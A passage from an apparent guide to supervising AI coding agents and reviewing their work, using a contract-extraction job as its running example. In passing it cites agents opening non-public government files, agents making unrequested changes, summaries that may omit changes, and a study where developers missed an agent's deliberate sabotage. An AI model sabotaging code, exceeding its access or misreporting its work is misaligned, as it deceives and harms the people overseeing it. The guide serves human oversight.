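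Both findings could therefore be true. Many developers may watch some of the time, while most corrections still wait until the agent stops.

Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. Most respondents used Claude Code, which stores a transcript by default, so many probably have a record but don't read it. An action they miss during the session may then go unnoticed for a long time.

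### Opened in June, discovered in August

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. One agent opened non-public government files in June, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. The discovery took at least a month even though OpenAI builds such agents and has more expertise in monitoring them than most of its customers do.

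In the contract job, the agent might upload confidential contracts to a public conversion website during the first hour. If nobody checks the log, the department may not find out until a supplier complains. An automatic alert for any connection outside an approved list could cut the delay to minutes. The department should also keep the session's log for several months, so it can work out which contracts were uploaded if it discovers the problem late.

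### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

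Anthropic interprets the numbers to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings at the time also steered beginners towards approving each action, and users who can refuse an action at a prompt have less need to interrupt the agent.

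Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate without users being more watchful. A user who interrupts once every 20 minutes on average would interrupt about 5% of turns if each lasted one minute, and about 10% if each lasted two. The data also cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have behaved differently from the start.

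Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and had Claude group the reasons. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. *The Data Is In, and It's Weird*, a blog post about the findings, points out that a 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Researchers would also have to count the errors that users watched without interrupting.

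A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

### Why attention fades

Older research on people and machines gives reason to doubt that anyone can watch an agent well for six hours. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

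Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes why operators struggle to oversee automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, which people do badly. The operator must also take over when the system fails, but has had little recent practice and may not know what the system has been doing. Wu and colleagues extend this argument to coding agents. They argue that as agents fail less often, users get less practice at catching the remaining failures.

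*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which here means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A supervisor who answers email while the agent works is in this situation. Experts are susceptible too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

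Some of this probably transfers to coding agents, because serious errors are rare and the supervisor usually has other work. But Mackworth's half-hour is not a measured limit for watching agents, because his task differed in important ways. His signal was easy to recognise and vanished at once, while a wrong notice period stays in the file and nobody can recognise it without checking the contract. An agent also produces a lot of text to read, whereas Mackworth's clock face was nearly empty.

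To measure that limit, researchers would have to plant errors at different times in a long session and count how many of them people catch. No such test seems to have been published. The nearest evidence is a study of more than 100 developers that Long and colleagues cite, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code. These figures suggest that people miss serious problems, but they don't show that people miss more of them later in a session.

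Until there is better evidence, short, deliberate checks are probably better than continuous watching. The supervisor could spend five minutes on the session at the start, after each context compaction and whenever an alert arrives.

### Signs that something is wrong

In Wu and colleagues' survey, the three most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent was going in the wrong direction (65%), taking a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or making unrequested changes (51%). An unusually long run is another warning sign. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

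| Sign | Example from the contracts | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Records give the original terms, although the department wanted the amended ones | A person compares a record with the contract and its amendments |
| Overcomplicated approach | The agent spends 40 minutes building a general document-reading system | A person glances at the log |
| More changed than asked | The agent rewrites last year's import code | A program lists changes outside the permitted folders |
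| Unusually long run | No new record appears for ten minutes | A timer sends an alert |

Programs should check for the last two signs, because a person would get tired of watching for them. The first two need a person's judgement, but only for a few minutes at a time.

A useful time limit depends on the job. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis based on a vendor's data, reports that the median agent session lasted one minute and only 1% lasted longer than 27 minutes. A general limit of 30 minutes would catch most unusual sessions, but it would also trigger an alert in every planned six-hour session. For the contracts, the supervisor can use the first 20 records as a guide. If each took 35 to 60 seconds, a record that takes three minutes is worth checking, and so is one that takes five seconds, because the agent may not have opened the PDF.

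A record with a wrong notice period may show none of these signs. A supervisor who checks the session should therefore compare at least one recent record with its contract, even if the log looks normal.

### Redirecting the agent or starting again

When something is wrong, the supervisor can send a correction and let the agent continue, or return to a saved state and start again with better instructions. Nobody seems to have compared these two approaches in a controlled test.

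Developers' accounts mostly favour restarting. Two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants found mid-run corrections inefficient and unreliable, and over a third of Wu and colleagues' respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. In *Show HN*, an online discussion of Rudel, a tool for analysing Claude Code sessions, one participant said that users stop an agent that starts badly because starting a new session is faster than correcting it.

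SWE-chat reports more encouraging evidence about corrections. Users objected in about half of all turns, yet a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users must often be able to correct an agent by message and still get a decent result, although the objections may have been concentrated in the sessions that went badly.

A correction may fail because the agent's earlier mistakes remain in its context. If the agent has confused the notice period with the renewal period, the correction is a single message alongside the mistaken explanation and dozens of records based on it. Starting a new session removes the confusion, but also anything useful the agent had worked out, such as which suppliers put their notice periods in an appendix.

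The supervisor also has to deal with the files and the conversation separately. If they restore the files but continue the conversation, the misreading stays in the context and the agent may repeat it. If they start a new conversation without restoring the files, the faulty records remain and the agent may copy their pattern.

A reasonable approach is to stop the agent first, since it otherwise writes about 13 more records every ten minutes. If the supervisor can explain the mistake in a sentence or two and little work depends on it, one correction is worth trying. The supervisor should then check the next five records, which the agent writes in less than four minutes. If the mistake returns, or the agent seems to have lost its original instructions, restarting is better.

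Before restarting, the supervisor should restore the files to their state before the first faulty record and add the correction to the opening instructions. They should also keep a copy of the transcript and any useful discoveries from the abandoned session.

Knowing the subject seems to help. In Anthropic's study of expertise, 19% of troubled sessions where the user appeared to be a novice at the task ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Expertise here meant understanding the task, not programming, so someone who knows supplier contracts may supervise this job better than a programmer who doesn't. However, Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people who steered well were more likely to be counted as experts.

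*Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent departs from the user's instructions and automatically sends it a correction. In a test with live users, engineers had to step in less often per session, and the agent had fewer failed tool calls. These results don't measure whether the finished code was better. A supervisor who steps in less often may also notice less of what the agent is doing.

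### Several agents at once

Many supervisors watch more than one agent. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in their own research organisation, all of whom regularly ran agents in parallel. Running three at once was most common, and one person sent small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. Developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

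Supervisors also lose time when they switch between agents. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If three agents each need an answer every half-hour, the supervisor is interrupted every ten minutes on average and may never fully return to their own work. Answering non-urgent questions together at set times would help, though some agents would then have to wait.

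Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work, records what each agent does and shows which ones need attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak and reported less effort in keeping track. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The study was small and could have missed a modest improvement, but the result makes sense because knowing which agent is waiting doesn't help a supervisor judge whether its work is right.

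If the purchasing department split the 400 contracts among four agents, extraction would take about 75 minutes instead of five hours. Each agent would need its own output folder so none could overwrite another's records. The supervisor would have to check each agent separately, because one might misread the notice period while the other three got it right. A sample of ten records from the whole batch would include only two or three from each agent. Checking ten from each would take 40 minutes instead of ten, so the department would get its records much sooner but the supervisor would not save any time.

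## Reviewing finished code and documents

When the agent stops for the last time, the supervisor has 400 records, the import code and a final report that probably describes the job as complete. The scheduled reviews have checked fewer than 3% of the values against the contracts, and perhaps nobody has read most of the code. The live import comes next, so this is the last chance to undo mistakes easily.

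### What to look at first

It is better to start a review by looking for faults that would make the rest of it pointless. If the agent recorded the original terms of every contract when the department wanted the amended ones, the quality of the import code hardly matters yet. A reviewer who reads the files in order may spend an hour on code that the agent has to throw away.

The supervisor should therefore begin with the requirements as stated in the original request, not in the agent's plan or report. Checking them one at a time also exposes missing work, which a list of the agent's changes would not show. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 63% compared an agent's code with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests.

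The supervisor next reads the list of changed files, which takes about a minute. For the contracts, the list should contain new records in the output folder and a few files of import code. If it also contains a changed test or settings file, the supervisor should find out why before reading further. The supervisor should get the list by comparing the files with the state saved before the session, because the agent's summary may leave something out. If the list is much longer than expected for the task, the supervisor has reason to send the work back and ask for smaller pieces.

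The riskiest parts come next, where a fault would do damage that is hard to undo or notice. In the import code, these are the lines that choose the database, overwrite existing suppliers and delete old entries. They are worth reading line by line even if the supervisor skims everything else.

Then the supervisor tries the result. They can run the import on a copy of the database and look up a few suppliers the way the purchasing staff would. Unusual cases, such as a contract without an end date, are the most informative. The supervisor can also run the import twice, because a second run might duplicate every record, which is easy to miss when reading the code.

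Reviewers can leave names, layout and wording until the end, because earlier corrections may remove the lines in question. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads diffs in a similar order, starting with the overall picture, then the key areas, then the small things. This order puts the most serious errors first, though nobody seems to have tested whether it catches more errors than any other.

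### Why an agent's code takes so long to judge

The same developer compared code to handwriting, which is quicker to read when it is your own. A reviewer who finds an odd-looking condition in a function has to work out the reason for it, or decide that there isn't one, while the person who wrote it remembers. Another interviewee wanted to make a very small change to an agent's code, something like a font size, and spent quite a while understanding the code first.

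Some developers review code without reading all of it. One looks only at each function's name, inputs and outputs, then asks the agent whether any functions that seem out of place are necessary. Another has the agent diagram how data moves through a large change, to check that the main components are all present and connected. The diagram helps reviewers find their way around the code, but the agent may draw the design it intended instead of the one it built.

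Reviewing every line doesn't help much if the reviewer can't judge the code. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing all of it and deciding that the lines "looked legit". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot, and 55% found changes that were large or spanned several files difficult to review. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

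The work then has to be reviewed again after every correction. Suppose the import code swaps the day and month in some dates, and the agent fixes this by changing one line in a shared function. The department's reminder system uses the same function to calculate cancellation deadlines, which are now wrong. The diff shows a single sensible change, but the fault is in a file the agent never touched.

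Rereading the whole change after each fix would be safest, but five fixes to a 1,000-line change would mean reading 6,000 lines in total. The supervisor can reduce the work by collecting all the findings before sending any back, and by saving the version they just reviewed so that the next diff shows only the corrections. Since a correction can break code that hasn't changed, the supervisor should also repeat the trial import every time.

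### When there is more work than people can review

In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to track 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) per engineer.

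| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

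If the percentages and the total share the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two thirds, while the number without one quadrupled.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The lost reviews may not have been catching many faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. But a reversal requires someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the whole change. For example, a wrong notice period would not lead to a reversal until the department missed a deadline.

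Developers can also repair a fault with a new change. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but do not rule out slower damage. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same gains.

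*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in public projects and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human participation. Some of the pull requests were probably trivial changes or experiments.

Most developers in the sabotage study mentioned earlier, *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), missed the deliberate faults during a task of about five hours, so more time for review would not solve the whole problem.

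### Keeping control without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project in which reading all the code was never feasible. A woman without formal training in software engineering used Claude Code to build a platform that a healthcare practice now relies on for tasks such as scheduling and payroll. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account, where they could, with six months of project records.

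She delegated the programming and much of the technical review but made the decisions with lasting effects herself. She approved or revised the approach to each feature before an agent built it, and nothing went live without her consent. She also decided which lessons entered the rulebook that the agents read at the start of every session. A bad rule there would affect all later work. The agents had no access to the practice's live data.

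The operator relied on several checks instead of reading the code. Each change had to pass the project's tests, and a separate agent then reviewed it without seeing the conversation that produced it. The operator also tried the change herself on a private copy of the platform. From time to time, she had fresh agents audit larger parts of the system. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had the original fault recreated to confirm that the test would then fail.

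These checks covered 69 of 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla took from four published security references. None of the references had guided the original work. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but a check can cover a topic and still miss faults in it. The references are also public, so the models may have learned from them.

The private copy worked well for anything the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, but some problems weren't visible to her. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and no failure appeared. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks returned nothing and 76 of the rest passed, it would show 95%, although only 76 of the 100 were known to have passed.

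In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. If the monitor had only been able to send alerts, the error would have wasted a few minutes of one person's time.

The purchasing department can avoid the same mistakes. Before the live import, the supervisor should restore the latest backup to an empty database and open a few supplier records, instead of relying on a message that the backup succeeded. Any report on the records should use all 400 as the total, including those for which a check returned nothing.

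This single case shows that a person can keep control of the important decisions without reading all the code, and documents how the substitutes for reading can fail. It can't show that the platform was secure or had fewer faults than one whose code somebody had read. The operator created both the platform and its controls, which may have made her account too favourable, and the reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. A similar project that collapsed might never have become a case study.

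### Reviewing documents by sampling

The supervisor can't test the contract records by running them. Automatic content checks can compare item codes and totals in all 400 records, but a person has to judge whether a value matches the meaning of the contract. Checking all 20,000 values by hand would take 55 hours, so the supervisor has to choose a sample.

If a share p of the fields is wrong and the supervisor checks n fields at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong field is

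1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of fields are wrong, a random sample of 299 fields has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Checking the sample at ten seconds per field takes about 50 minutes.

A reviewer can miss an error that is in the sample. One who recognises only half of the errors they look at will find an error in 0.5% of fields, so the sample has to grow to 598 fields and the work to 100 minutes. The supervisor can measure the share of errors they recognise by using planted errors, as for the automatic checks, but a colleague has to plant them.

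By the rule of three, if a sample of 299 fields contains no errors, the whole set could still contain about 200 wrong values. If the sample contains three errors, the whole set could plausibly contain anywhere from about 40 wrong values to almost 600. Correcting only those three would achieve little. The supervisor should find out what caused them, have the agent correct every record with the same cause, and then draw a new sample, because the corrections may have introduced new errors.

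The calculation assumes that the supervisor draws each field separately from the whole set. Checking whole contracts is more convenient, because the PDF is already open, but it can easily miss errors concentrated in a few contracts. Suppose the agent opened the wrong PDF for four contracts, and all 200 wrong fields are in those four. A supervisor who checks six whole contracts reviews 300 fields, about as many as before, but has only a 6% chance of including one of the four. To reach 95%, the supervisor would have to check 211 of the 400 contracts.

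Random fields avoid this problem because 299 of them come from about 211 different contracts. When an entire record is wrong, the supervisor can detect it from one telling field, such as the supplier's name. Checking that field in 211 contracts takes about 35 minutes, plus the time to open the files. But if each of the four contracts has one wrong value, and nobody knows in which field, the supervisor has to check all 10,550 fields in the 211 contracts, which takes about 29 hours.

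The right unit to sample therefore depends on how the errors cluster:

| Where the errors are | Example | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | An occasional misread digit | Random fields from the whole set |
| In a few contracts | The agent opened the wrong PDF | One telling field in many contracts |
| In one field | The agent confused notice and renewal periods | Every field in a few contracts |
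| In one part of the session | The agent lost a rule after context compaction | Some contracts from each batch |
| In one type of document | The agent misread scanned pages | A separate sample of each type |

The supervisor doesn't know the pattern of errors in advance, so a mixed sample is safer than a large sample of one kind. Checking five complete contracts takes about 42 minutes, and checking the supplier's name in 211 contracts takes another 35. Where a single error in a field would be expensive, it is better to check that field in every contract. Checking the notice period in all 400 takes 67 minutes, which is probably less time than the department would spend dealing with one missed cancellation.

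### What a second reviewer adds

If one person can't review everything, a second model could also review the work. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 12% of developers used another AI tool to review an agent's code, and 21% asked another developer.

Having a second model approve or reject code is cheap but unreliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the results classified 55 as wrong. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. Even the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78%.

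Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong fixes and rejected about 9% of the correct ones. By the researchers' count, about 17% of Django fixes that pass the usual tests are wrong. At those average rates, a second model's approval would lower the chance that a fix is wrong from 17% to about 11%. That reduction is worth the price of an Opus review, around nine cents, but it doesn't justify merging without further review.

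The reviewers may have been somewhat better than this result suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting those fixes could have been reasonable. The unflattering result is more credible because two of the three researchers work for a company that develops a tool with such a reviewer.

Adding a reviewer model from another company may help catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather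 than a different one. The study has a single author, who could not fully verify some of the older records.

The second model also needs the requirements. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested reviewers on code that was wrong only because it broke a particular field's conventions. One function divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A model reviewing the contract records would need the department's definition of a notice period. It should list possible errors without changing the records, because *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found cases in which a reviewing model replaced correct code with code that failed.

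Human reviewers notice different things from AI reviewers. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared their comments on instruction files for agents, which are documents more than code. In 78% of cases where people and AI tools had both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. About a quarter of the people's comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI's. The AI commented on formatting far more often than people did.

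Such comparisons favour people because they count what the AI missed but not what the people missed. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) counted both in a test of how well reviewers find usability problems in software. Two AI tools together found 46% of the problems that human inspectors had reported, plus 55 problems that no inspector had found.

A person still has to spend time reviewing a model's extra findings. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 17% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 57% of those made by people. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some, and a person working with such a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone. For the contracts, the supervisor could have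 a second model compare all 400 records with the PDFs, then personally check the values it flags. The supervisor would still need to check a random sample of records, since the model will miss some errors.

A second reviewer helps only if they have time to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, overloaded reviewers mostly approved without comment. The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first reviewer's findings. This avoids undue influence and makes it possible to estimate how much both have missed.

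Suppose two people check the same 598 fields. The first finds six errors and the second finds four, including two of the first person's six. The second person therefore caught a third of the errors the first person found. If the second person caught the same share of all the errors, the sample contains about 12. The two people found eight between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors, such as a price that a later amendment replaced.
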